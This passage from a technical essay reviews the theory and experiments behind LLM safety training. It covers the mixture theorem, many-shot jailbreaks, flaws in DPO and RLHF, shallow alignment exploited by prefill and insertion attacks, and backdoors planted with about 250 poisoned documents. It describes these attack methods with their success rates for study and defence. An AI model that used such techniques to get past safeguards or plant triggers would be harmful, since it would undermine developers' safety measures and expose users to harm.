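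The result therefore depends mostly on the mixture assumption. Under that assumption, bad behaviour comes from something like a consistent character, so a rude sentence in the prompt is evidence that the next one will be rude too.

Wolf and colleagues defend treating a language model as a weighted mixture of sources by pointing to the training data. Web text comes from many sources, some much worse behaved than others, and a model that predicts it well has to infer which kind of source the text came from. This is plausible for a model that has only been pretrained, since someone who has written three rude comments will probably write a fourth. But post-training adjusts the network's parameters rather than the weights of the mixture, and nobody has shown that the result is still a useful mixture.

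They also show that a simple classifier can separate good statements from bad ones using the internal states of LLaMA models, with an average accuracy of about 95% across 100 behaviours. This is evidence that the models represent the difference, but not that the probabilities they give to whole texts split into two parts.

Among texts that fit in a finite context window, some α above zero exists as long as every text has a positive probability, but it can be too small to matter. For the model that is rude 1% of the time, if the bad part is always rude and the window holds N sentences, α is at most 0.01^N. The theorem then requires a prompt longer than the window.

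### Do the parts have to stay distinguishable?

The theorem also requires the KL divergence between the two parts to stay above β at every length. This condition could easily fail, because the good part might begin to imitate the bad sentences in its context. Wolf and colleagues prove a version that allows the divergence to shrink with length n, but more slowly than 1/n.

The conclusion seems to need even less than that, because if the good part comes to predict the same continuations as the bad part, it also produces the unwanted behaviour.

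A short calculation confirms this. The mixture gives every text at least α times its probability under the bad part, so the expected KL divergences between the bad part and the whole model, summed over the sentences of a text, total at most log 1/α. If log 1/α is 20 and the text has 4,000 sentences, the divergence is at most 0.005 for at least one sentence. By Pinsker's inequality, the model's average score on that sentence is within 0.1 of the bad part's.

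So if a model is a true mixture, some prompt can always bring the unwanted behaviour back, provided the context window is long enough. How long the prompt must be depends on β, and without distinguishability the guarantee requires 4,000 sentences instead of 2.4.

### Does truncated sampling make α zero?

Many services discard improbable tokens before they pick the next one. This gives some texts a probability of exactly zero, which seems to break the assumption that α is positive.

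Truncation mainly prevents rare accidents in ordinary use and doesn't help much against an attacker. The network still computes all the probabilities, and a user can type sentences that the service would never generate. In the example with β = 10, truncation would probably suppress the bad part after one sentence, when its weight is 0.0045%. After three sentences, it would suppress the good part instead. Wolf and colleagues note that their prompts also work with greedy decoding, because the whole model has moved to the bad part by then.

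### Do models update like Bayesians?

A mixture follows Bayes' rule automatically, so if real models break the rule, they are probably not simple mixtures.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested a consequence of the rule called the martingale property. Suppose a model has seen some coin flips and predicts heads with a probability of 60%. If it then generates more flips and predicts again, its new predictions should still average 60%, because the flips it generated add no new information. Falck and colleagues found violations of this property in three experiments and concluded that learning from a prompt isn't Bayesian.

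More recent results are mostly similar. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that models "generally violate Bayes' rule" when they update beliefs within a prompt. *BayesBench* (2026) tested seven models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, by giving them evidence over several turns of a conversation. Larger models accumulated the evidence better, but their updates only occasionally matched the correct ones. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that in games with hidden information, updating was roughly Bayesian in early rounds and got worse as the interaction went on.

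These tests concern beliefs about hidden quantities or opponents, not harmful behaviour. They are a good reason to distrust the exact prompt lengths in the theorem, but a weaker reason to doubt that bad examples make bad behaviour more likely, since evidence can shift a model in the right direction by the wrong amount.

### Hundreds of examples

A more direct test is to fill a prompt with examples of an assistant behaving badly. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reports tests with up to 256 such examples. Claude 2.0 usually still refused harmful requests after a handful of examples, but answered them after a large enough number. The effect followed a power law, in which the negative logarithm of the harmful answer's probability falls in proportion to some power of the number of examples. If that power is −0.5, for instance, quadrupling the number of examples halves the negative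 logarithm. Learning from examples in harmless tasks followed a power law too.

This supports the central idea of Wolf and colleagues, because a model's ability to learn a new task from examples also seems to let it learn a behaviour that training had suppressed. Anthropic also found that larger models often needed fewer examples, possibly because they learn better from a prompt.

But the theory suggested that about three sentences would be enough, and these prompts had to be far longer. The two results are compatible, since the theorem guarantees only that some short prompt exists. It evidently doesn't predict how an ordinary series of bad examples will work.

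Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, adapted the mixture to fit such data. In their formula, a model that has read n examples of a behaviour gives the next example a probability of

$$\frac{w_-\,p_-^{\,Kn+1}+w_+\,p_+^{\,Kn+1}}{w_-\,p_-^{\,Kn}+w_+\,p_+^{\,Kn}}$$

w₋ and w₊ are the starting weights of the two parts, and p₋ and p₊ are the probabilities they give to each example. The new term, K, measures how much the model learns from one example. Suppose p₋ is 0.9, p₊ is 0.1, and the bad part starts with a weight of 1 in 10,000. The two parts have equal weight after about 4 examples if K is 1, and after about 84 if K is 0.05.

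Arora and colleagues fitted the formula to seven models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Its average error was 16.3% of the mean probability, compared with 16.0% for a logistic curve and 16.8% for a power law, neither of which is based on Bayes' rule. They therefore don't claim to have proved that models are Bayesian. In small models trained on artificial data, their formula best predicted the rest of a curve from its first 5%.

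They also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. According to the fit, tuning lowered the starting weight of unsafe behaviours, but the weight still rose to its maximum with enough examples. Wolf and colleagues would expect this if post-training changes α and little else.

### Evidence adds up slowly

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe the slow change differently. In their model, each new example counts for less than the one before. After N examples, the log odds in favour of the suppressed behaviour are

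$$b+c\,N^{1-d}$$

where b is the starting value, c is the strength of the evidence, and d is a discount between 0 and 1. With b = −10 and c = 1, the behaviour takes over after 10 examples if there is no discount, and after 100 if d is 0.5.

The discount also makes safety training more valuable. In Wolf and colleagues' theorem, doubling log 1/α at most doubles the prompt length, while with d = 0.5 the same change roughly quadruples the number of examples.

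Bigelow and colleagues tested this on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models read up to 128 examples of a persona that post-training suppresses, such as a psychopathic one, and then answered whether they would make a given statement. The probability of an in-character answer followed an S-shaped curve as the number of examples grew, as the formula predicts. Activation steering shifted the curve by adding a constant to the log odds. In Llama 3.1 8B, the predicted number of examples at which the persona took over correlated at 0.97 with the measured number across different steering strengths.

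The fit is impressive, though it uses four adjustable parameters and describes averages over many prompts. Agreeing with a callous statement is also very different from giving working instructions for an attack.

### Can training change more than the starting weight?

If training could only lower α, a long enough series of bad examples would always bring the unwanted behaviour back. Anthropic's 2024 results fitted this pattern. Fine-tuning a model to refuse prompts containing such a series raised the number of examples an attacker needed, but with enough of them the harmful answers came back.

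Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, got a more encouraging result with Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned it on about 4,000 texts, including series of bad examples that ended with a proper response. Before this training, a prompt with 48 bad examples easily misaligned the model. Afterwards, such prompts hardly ever worked, and the model also refused fewer harmless requests.

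The training had flattened the relationship between the number of bad examples and the probability of a bad response. In three of the four test sets, more bad examples made a bad response less likely, though only very slightly in two of them. The good part of the mixture had learned to respond properly after a long run of bad examples, so such a run was no longer strong evidence against the good part.

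Other prompts, or much longer ones, might still bring the behaviour back. On one test set, Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that the fine-tuned model would start to fail at around 256 examples, or about 32,000 tokens, which is four times the context window they give for the model. They tested only one small model, so it is unclear how well the method works on larger ones.

Long prompts can also weaken refusals even when they contain no evidence of bad behaviour. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, with prompts containing 512 harmful or 512 harmless examples. Tuning made the model more resistant to the harmful examples but more vulnerable after the harmless ones. A mixture can't easily explain this, because harmless text shouldn't favour the bad part. The cause may have more to do with models' general problems with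 long contexts.

### Newer models and their filters

The theorem describes a model on its own, but a company can check prompts before the model reads them. In one of Anthropic's tests in 2024, screening and modifying prompts cut the success rate of many-example attacks from 61% to 2%.

Such filters also make newer results harder to interpret. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) reports a 0% success rate for prompts with 256 examples on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's filters blocked the prompts before the model could answer, so the result doesn't show whether the model itself would have resisted.

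Other jailbreaks still work on recent models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, studied 28 of them on Claude models up to Opus 4.6. As safeguards improve, attackers need more complex jailbreaks, which can make the model's answers worse. Jailbreaks lowered benchmark performance by an average of 33.1% in the small model Haiku 4.5, but only 7.7% in Opus 4.6. The theorem does not cover this loss of performance, because it predicts how badly a model behaves and not how competently.

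### A short prompt can be hard to find

The theorem also doesn't predict how much work it takes to find a prompt. Its proof takes sentences from the bad part, which nobody can access directly.

Wolf and colleagues partly address this with a second theorem, which shows that most sufficiently long texts from the bad part would work. With their estimates for Llama 2, about five sentences would be enough in 90% of cases. So the difficulty is writing text typical of the bad part. This is easy for rudeness, because anyone can write rude sentences, and a fine-tuned copy of an open model can write them automatically.

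Other behaviours may be practically impossible to elicit. Suppose someone has secretly trained a model to misbehave only after it reads a password of 20 random lowercase letters and digits. A one-line prompt containing the password would misalign the model. But there are about 10^31 possible passwords, so an attacker or safety tester who doesn't know the right one would almost certainly never find it.

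## Does a proof about the optimum of safety training describe the trained model?

Post-training makes harmful responses rarer. For one standard kind of post-training, a short formula gives the probability of a harmful response after perfect training. Real training falls short of this ideal, and in some experiments it has moved the model in the wrong direction.

### What perfect training would leave

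In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model, which gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). They then adjust the language model π to raise its average score, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model π_ref. The objective is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The penalty helps preserve the starting model's general abilities, and β sets the penalty's strength. This β is unrelated to the one in Wolf and colleagues' theorem, which measures how easily the two parts of a mixture can be told apart.

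To get the best possible π, multiply each response's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

To check that no other model does better, solve this formula for the reward, which gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. With this expression in place of r, the objective becomes

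$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are equal, so the objective is highest exactly when π = π*.

Suppose the starting model complies with a harmful request 10% of the time. Refusing earns a reward of 1, complying earns 0, and β is 0.1. Refusals then have a weight of 0.9 × e^10, or about 19,800, and compliant responses keep their weight of 0.1. The optimum therefore complies with about 5 in a million such requests, or about 5,000 in a billion.

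The result is very sensitive to β. With β = 1, the optimum would comply 3.9% of the time, and with β = 0.05, about once in four billion requests. But it never reaches zero, because a finite reward can only multiply a probability by a positive number. (Whether an attacker can exploit what remains depends on further assumptions, such as those of the mixture theorem.)

The formula also applies to each prompt separately. If a jailbreak makes the starting model comply in all but one of 100,000 cases, the optimum for that prompt still complies 82% of the time.

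### How much reward can training gain?

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, use the formula to calculate the most that any training method could gain. They prove that the optimum raises the average reward by exactly

$$\beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi^*)\big]$$

The proof averages the expression for r over the optimum's responses, then over the starting model's responses, and subtracts, which cancels the term β log Z. In the example above, the two divergences are about 0.105 and 0.895, which add up to 1. The gain is therefore 0.1, which matches the rise in the refusal rate from 90% to almost 100%.

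The reward of π* also limits methods that don't use the objective. For any cap on the KL divergence from the starting model, the highest possible reward is that of π* for some β. Researchers can estimate this limit before training by sampling responses from the starting model and weighting each by exp(r/β). About 1,000 samples per prompt were usually enough, though small values of β need more.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues then compared the limit with real methods. They used Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful responses. Three common training methods, PPO, GRPO and DPO, stayed well below the limit at every KL divergence tested, even after an extensive search for good settings. Best-of-N, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, came very close to the limit. But at the largest divergences, this required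 almost 10,000 responses per request, which is impractical for a deployed service.

So in this experiment, the formula did not describe the models that training produced. A developer who relied on it would probably have underestimated how often the trained models would give harmful responses.

### What if the reward is slightly wrong?

The theorem holds for any reward, but it sets a limit on safety only if the reward measures safety perfectly. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used a reward model trained on human preferences in their experiment. Even the success of best-of-N therefore shows only that the responses scored well on that model, which is not quite the same as being safe.

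They also calculate that the harm from an imperfect reward depends on exp(error/β), so it can grow exponentially as the error grows or as β shrinks. Suppose 0.1% of the starting model's responses begin with a refusal but then give the harmful instructions anyway, and the reward model mistakenly gives these responses a reward of 1.2 instead of 0. They make up 0.8% of the optimum's responses with β = 0.1, 5.7% with β = 0.05, and 96% with β = 0.02. A developer who weakened the penalty to get rid of the last harmful responses would make these much more common.

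Averaging n reward models shrinks the loss in proportion to 1/√n if their errors are independent and have mean zero. But reward models often share a base model, so they may also share errors, which averaging doesn't remove.

### Training on preferences directly

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does not use a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard assumption about how people choose between two options. In this model, a person prefers response y⁺ to response y⁻ with probability σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). If one response has a reward higher by 1, for instance, people prefer it 73% of the time.

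They then replace each reward with β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the terms with Z cancel. What remains is a loss that depends only on the language model and its starting version:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right)$$

Rafailov and colleagues prove that under mild conditions, this substitution can represent every reward function with some model π, apart from an added term that depends only on the prompt and doesn't affect the optimum. So DPO reaches the same optimum as reinforcement learning if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the comparisons cover all possible responses, and training achieves the lowest possible loss.

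Real datasets often contain just one pair of responses per prompt, and the loss then depends only on how the ratio of their probabilities changes from the starting model. Suppose the starting model gives one refusal 60% of the time, gives another 30% of the time, and complies 10% of the time, and a labeler prefers the first refusal to the second. If a trained model gives the first refusal 3% of the time, gives the second 0.01% of the time, and complies about 97% of the time, the loss with β = 0.1 improves from 0.69 to 0.47. It improves because the second refusal became 3,000 times rarer and the first only 20 times rarer.

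The penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't reliably prevent this. If the data always favour one response over the other, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so it has no finite optimum. *Suan* (2026) describes a variant called identity preference optimization, designed to keep the gap from growing without limit.

### When training on refusals reduces refusals

In practice, the loss can fall as intended while the preferred responses become less probable. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) studies this effect and calls it likelihood displacement.

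They first trained three small models on one prompt at a time, with single-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 during training, and the probability of "Yes" rose. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and the answers that became more likely included "No" and "Never".

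This happens because of how the model scores tokens. Each token's score is the dot product of its own list of numbers, W, with the network's final list, h. Training pushes h in the direction of W(preferred) − W(dispreferred). If the two tokens mean nearly the same thing, the subtraction cancels most of what they share, and the difference can point towards a quite different meaning.

A made-up example with two numbers per token shows how. The first number stands for agreement and the second for emphasis:

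- "Yes" is (2, 0).
- "No" is (−2, 0).
- "Never" is (−3, 1).

The direction from "Never" to "No" is (1, −1). Moving one unit in that direction lowers the score of "Never" by 4 and the score of "No" by 2, so the gap between them widens as intended, but it also raises the score of "Yes" by 2.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score for each pair. Let H⁺ be the sum of the model's final lists over all positions of the preferred response, and H⁻ the same sum for the dispreferred one. The score is

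$$\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\|H^+\|^2$$

and a higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability. The theory behind it treats the final lists as numbers that training can adjust freely, although in a real network they all depend on the same weights. It also assumes infinitely small training steps. Despite these simplifications, the score worked well in tests. On a standard dataset, Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking, and the groups with higher scores always had the larger falls.

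They then trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and the training data favoured refusals. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. On the training requests, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The results were similar on requests held back for testing. The training had no goal other than refusal, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop.

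Filtering the data fixed the problem in these experiments. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores, refusals became more common instead. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more. Adding a term that directly rewards the preferred response also prevented the drop, but it raised refusals less than filtering did.

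A developer who measures the refusal rate after training would notice that it fell from 74% to 33%. The experiment is mainly a warning against relying on the proof, because the rate fell even though the training method has the right optimum and the loss went down as it should.

Later papers mostly try to change the training method. *DPO-Shift* (2025) modifies the reward of the rejected response in the Bradley–Terry formula, and *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) replaces the single optimization with two nested ones. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still calls the problem critical and links it to pairs with a weak or ambiguous preference. *Suan* attributes it to the form of the gradients, so cleaner data may not fully solve it.

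### A change in the first few tokens

Training can also raise the refusal rate while leaving most of the model's behaviour unchanged. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mainly changes a model's predictions for the first few tokens of a response, a pattern called shallow alignment. Even a model without safety training will usually continue a response that starts with "I cannot" as a refusal, so training can produce refusals by changing only the opening.

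A prefill attack exploits this weakness by making the response begin with words such as "Sure, here is a detailed guide", and the model often carries on from there. The attacker must be able to write part of the model's response. Anyone who runs an open model can do this, but a commercial service can block it.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found that the KL divergence between the trained and untrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests fell from about 1.8 at the start of the response to about 0.5 later on. But training still changes later tokens somewhat. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), ordinary DPO training made the tokens of unsafe responses about 27 times less probable on average, even at positions 20 to 100.

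In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue that safety also depends on a small part of the vocabulary. They identified the 50 tokens that safety training favours most on harmful requests, including "I", "cannot" and "but". Raising the scores of these tokens in Qwen2.5-7B cut the share of harmful responses from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising those of 50 random tokens had almost no effect. However, blocking the 50 tokens completely raised the share only to 41.5%, so the model evidently had other ways to avoid a harmful response in most cases.

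### A nearly optimal model can still be shallow

The theoretical optimum is not shallowly aligned. Suppose that after a harmful opening, the starting model changes course and refuses 1% of the time, and this receives the same reward as any other refusal. With β = 0.1, the optimum would change course 99.6% of the time.

But a model can do almost as well on the objective without learning this. One such model writes the harmful opening by itself in 5 of a million responses, then continues exactly as the starting model would, and is otherwise identical to the optimum. By the formula for the objective, it falls short of the best possible value by β times its KL divergence from π*, which comes to about 0.000003. Such a small gap creates almost no training pressure to close it. However, an attacker who supplies the opening gets a harmful response 99% of the time instead of 0.4%.

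Even a proof that training comes extremely close to the optimum would not show that the model resists prefill attacks. The objective averages over responses that the model writes, and a prefill attack starts the response with text the model would almost never write.

### Why do the later tokens change so little?

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. When a model learns to imitate a text, training pushes up each token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. A token with a probability of 0.01 gets a strong push, while one at 0.999 gets almost none. Once a refusal has begun, the rest of it is fairly predictable, so the model learns little from the rest.

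Their proof has four steps:

1. Assume that after some position in each training response, the starting model gives every following token a probability above 1 − ε. They call this autoregressive consistency.
2. At those later positions, a small change in the scores then barely changes the probabilities. The matrix of derivatives has a size of at most √(2ε).
3. If the scores change at a rate of at most C when the weights change, the probabilities change at a rate of at most C√(2ε). Later tokens therefore contribute little to each training step, both in DPO and in direct imitation of refusals.
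4. After a small enough step, the later tokens are still nearly certain, so the same argument applies to the next step.

The theorem concludes that the model's later predictions stay close to those of the starting model. It assumes that certain derivatives stay bounded and that the training steps are small in total. It also takes for granted that the early tokens change enough to produce refusals.

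The first assumption doesn't match the measurements. On 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful response, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave the later tokens an average probability of about 0.5. With ε = 0.5, the factor √(2ε) is 1, so the bound no longer shows any reduction. The average push on a later token would still be half its maximum. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their data support only a weaker version of the assumption. The idea remains plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it for these models.

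Bach and colleagues argue for a different explanation but don't prove it. They suggest that the training signal weakens at later positions, because later tokens depend on longer chains of computation and because early tokens influence everything that follows. The first reason is doubtful for transformers, since attention connects any two positions directly.

The two accounts also imply different results for training on examples in which a harmful response turns back to a refusal late in the text. If later positions were inherently hard to train, these examples should have little effect. If later tokens are merely too predictable, the examples should work well, because a refusal in the middle of harmful text is hard to predict.

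### Did the remedies work?

Lyu and colleagues tested this with a new attack. They cut off a refusal at a random point, added a short piece of a harmful response, and let the model continue. The attack succeeded more than 75% of the time on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it. The responses often began with a long refusal, so protecting only the opening is not enough.

They then gave Llama-2-7B-Chat three kinds of extra training. The first used ordinary refusals. The second, which Qi and colleagues had proposed, trained the model to refuse after a harmful opening. The third inserted harmful text at random points, selected the point where the model was most likely to continue it, and trained the model to return to a refusal. The table shows how often attacks with 25 and 100 harmful tokens succeeded.

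| Extra training | Insertion attack, 25 tokens | Insertion attack, 100 tokens | Prefill attack, 25 tokens | Prefill attack, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 76.6% | 85.8% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| Refusals after a harmful opening | 18.4% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 20.9% |
| Refusals after inserted harmful text | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 21.2% |

Both kinds of recovery training helped a great deal, which favours predictability over position as the explanation. Neither made the model safe against harmful openings longer than the 50 tokens used in training. On Gemma-2-9b-it, training with inserted text protected somewhat less against prefill attacks than training with harmful openings. But on Llama-2-7B-Chat, training with inserted text also helped against a different kind of attack, reducing the success rate of GCG, an automated search for adversarial suffixes, from 34.5% of harmful requests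 to 2.5%.

Bach and colleagues instead penalize tokens that the starting model favours more than the trained one does. They also exaggerate the change that safety training made, by moving the trained model's scores 20% further from the starting model's, and train the model to imitate the result. For a one-token response, moving the scores this way would turn the optimum for β into the optimum for β/1.2.

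The results varied widely between models. Prefill attacks became less successful in all four:

- Llama-2-7B-Chat: from 23.0% to 0.5%
- Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: from 90.1% to 14.8%
- Qwen-3-8B-Instruct: from 96.1% to 16.4%
- Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct: from 85.9% to 44.3%

Scores on general ability tests hardly changed. Qi and colleagues' simpler method did about as well, with a success rate of 0.8% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the only model for which the comparison is reported.

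Later fine-tuning can undo gains in safety, so Wang and colleagues keep a model's predictions for safety-related tokens close to their original values while it learns a new task. Even with this method, when up to 10% of the new training data was harmful, attacks succeeded on 6% to 9% of requests in one benchmark and on 14% to 30% in another.

Some newer work measures success by how far the change extends into the response. The training in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* raised the suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 from a factor of about 27 to a factor of about 8,100. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports a KL divergence that stays high throughout responses to harmful requests and low on general ones. These results are encouraging, but a large KL divergence from the original model shows only that the model has changed, which would also be true of a model that wrote gibberish.

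*ShallowDefend* (2026) does the opposite and keeps the change near the start of the response. Its model first assesses the request and writes an explicit decision, which the rest of the answer then follows.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reinserts the special tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn in the middle of a response, which can make the model stop and refuse. The method uses information that the model already has. At these tokens, and only there, the model's internal state distinguishes a harmful response from a harmless one more clearly as the harmful response gets longer.

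## What do unlimited and representative data hide?

A developer can train and test a model only on a sample of requests, and users then send different ones. Theorems about learning usually assume that the sample is large enough and that it comes from the same distribution as the requests users will send. Either assumption can fail without the other, and collecting more data helps only with the first.

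### What a learning guarantee covers

The simplest guarantee concerns a learner that picks one model from a finite set H and makes no errors on N training examples. If the examples are independent draws from a distribution D, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the model's error rate on new examples from D is at most

$$\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(1/\delta)}{N}$$

The proof is similar to that of Cheng and colleagues' sampling bound. A model with an error rate above ε gets all N examples right with probability less than e^(−εN). There are at most |H| such models, so the probability that at least one of them gets every example right is less than |H|e^(−εN). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula.

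A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights has 2^(1.28 × 10^11) possible settings, so this formula requires about 9 trillion independent examples to guarantee an error rate below 1%. More refined theorems can require fewer examples, but they usually guarantee the same thing, a low average error on new samples from the same source.

Even with unlimited data, such a guarantee allows any behaviour on inputs that D almost never produces. Suppose that one in a million training requests is in Basque. A model that mishandles all of these and no others has an error rate of one in a million. If a company offers the model in a region where half the requests are in Basque, the model fails half the time. In general, if no request is more than w times as likely in use as in training, the error rate in use is at most w times as high. Here w is 500,000. If a request that occurs in use could never occur in training,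 w is infinite and there is no bound.

Theorems that cover inputs outside the training distribution, such as the one by Huang and colleagues about longer inputs, need further assumptions about the network or how it learns.

### Reasoning learned from easy examples

Another such theorem, from *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), shows that reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer can teach a transformer to reason step by step, but only with the right training data.

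In their task, the prompt lists the links of two separate chains of n points each, in any order, followed by a starting point on one of them. The model must name the last point of that chain. It writes one point at a time and stops when it reaches the end of either chain. It earns a reward of 1 for the correct end and 0 for the other. Under a standard conjecture about circuits, no transformer of fixed depth can solve this for every n in a single step.

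Whether training succeeds depends on how far the starting points are from the end of the chain:

- **With easy examples:** A fixed share c of the examples start within a constant number of steps of the end, and all the others start at least some fixed fraction of the chain's length away. After a training time of order n²/(cε²), each step the model writes moves forward along the chain with probability at least 1 − ε. This holds for every starting point, including those that never occurred in training.
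- **Without easy examples:** Every example starts more than a fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end. The model's behaviour then stays almost exactly as it was at the start, for a training time that grows exponentially with n.

The reason is that an untrained model sometimes steps backwards or jumps to a distant point or to the other chain. After a long jump, it is equally likely to finish on either chain, so the reward doesn't indicate which steps were good. If each step has a 10% chance of such a jump, a model that starts 5 steps from the end has at most a 59% chance of arriving without one. From 500 steps away, the chance is at most about 10^−23.

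The proof uses exact average gradients, which amounts to unlimited data, so a shortage of examples doesn't cause the failure. The result also implies that training on exactly the distribution the model will be used on can be a mistake if that distribution contains only hard problems.

The theorem covers a single layer without softmax in its attention, in which training changes only the attention scores. The model must also start with a slight preference for moving forward. But experiments on real language models pointed in the same direction. Ran-Milo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to solve systems of arithmetic equations and tested it on problems of difficulty 15:

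- Training only on problems of difficulty 15 gave an accuracy of 52.9%.
- Training on a mixture of difficulties from 1 to 15 gave 96.2%.
- Training on a mixture from 1 to 10 gave 91.6%, although the model never saw a problem as hard as those in the test.

The paper describes the first result as a complete failure to generalize, which seems too strong for a model that got more than half the problems right. Training on very easy problems alone didn't work either. The experiments show that a training set that matches the test perfectly isn't always the best one to train on. They cover only mathematics in small models, so they don't show whether safety training has the same weakness.

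### How many planted documents does it take?

Web text also includes whatever people plant there. In a poisoning attack, someone adds documents to the training data so that the model misbehaves when its input contains a particular phrase, called a trigger, and behaves normally otherwise.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many documents this takes. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. The training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which were meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. They ran every combination three times.

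The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. The table compares the two assumptions, at an average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document.

| Model size | Training tokens | Documents needed for a 0.1% share | Share made up by 250 documents |
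|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,000 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 24,000 | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |

If attackers need a fixed number of documents, a larger training set gives them more places to plant those documents and no extra work. Larger models would be safer if attackers needed a fixed share of the training data, because few people could plant 155,000 documents.

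Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

### Why average quality hardly changes

As the training data grow, the share made up by 250 documents approaches zero. These documents would be negligible in a theorem about unlimited data, and their effect on average quality is in fact negligible.

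Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) prove in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that if the training objective depends smoothly enough on the poisoned share ε, the loss on clean data generally rises in proportion to ε². Going from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens makes the share made up by 250 poisoned documents about 22 times smaller and, under this relationship, the increase in average loss about 470 times smaller. In their pretraining runs, the exponent was not a whole number, but the increase still shrank with the share. A developer who watches only the average loss is therefore less likely to notice the same 250 documents in a larger training set.

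It is less clear why a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough to plant the behaviour. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses a very simple classifier. When the poisoned share falls by a factor of 100, a linear version needs a trigger 10 times as strong to keep the same success rate, while a version that learns its own features needs one only about 3 times as strong. This may be part of the explanation, but the theory still predicts that an attack with an unchanged trigger fades as the poisoned share approaches zero. In the experiments with language models, the attack didn't fade over the range tested.

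### Does the result extend to worse behaviour?

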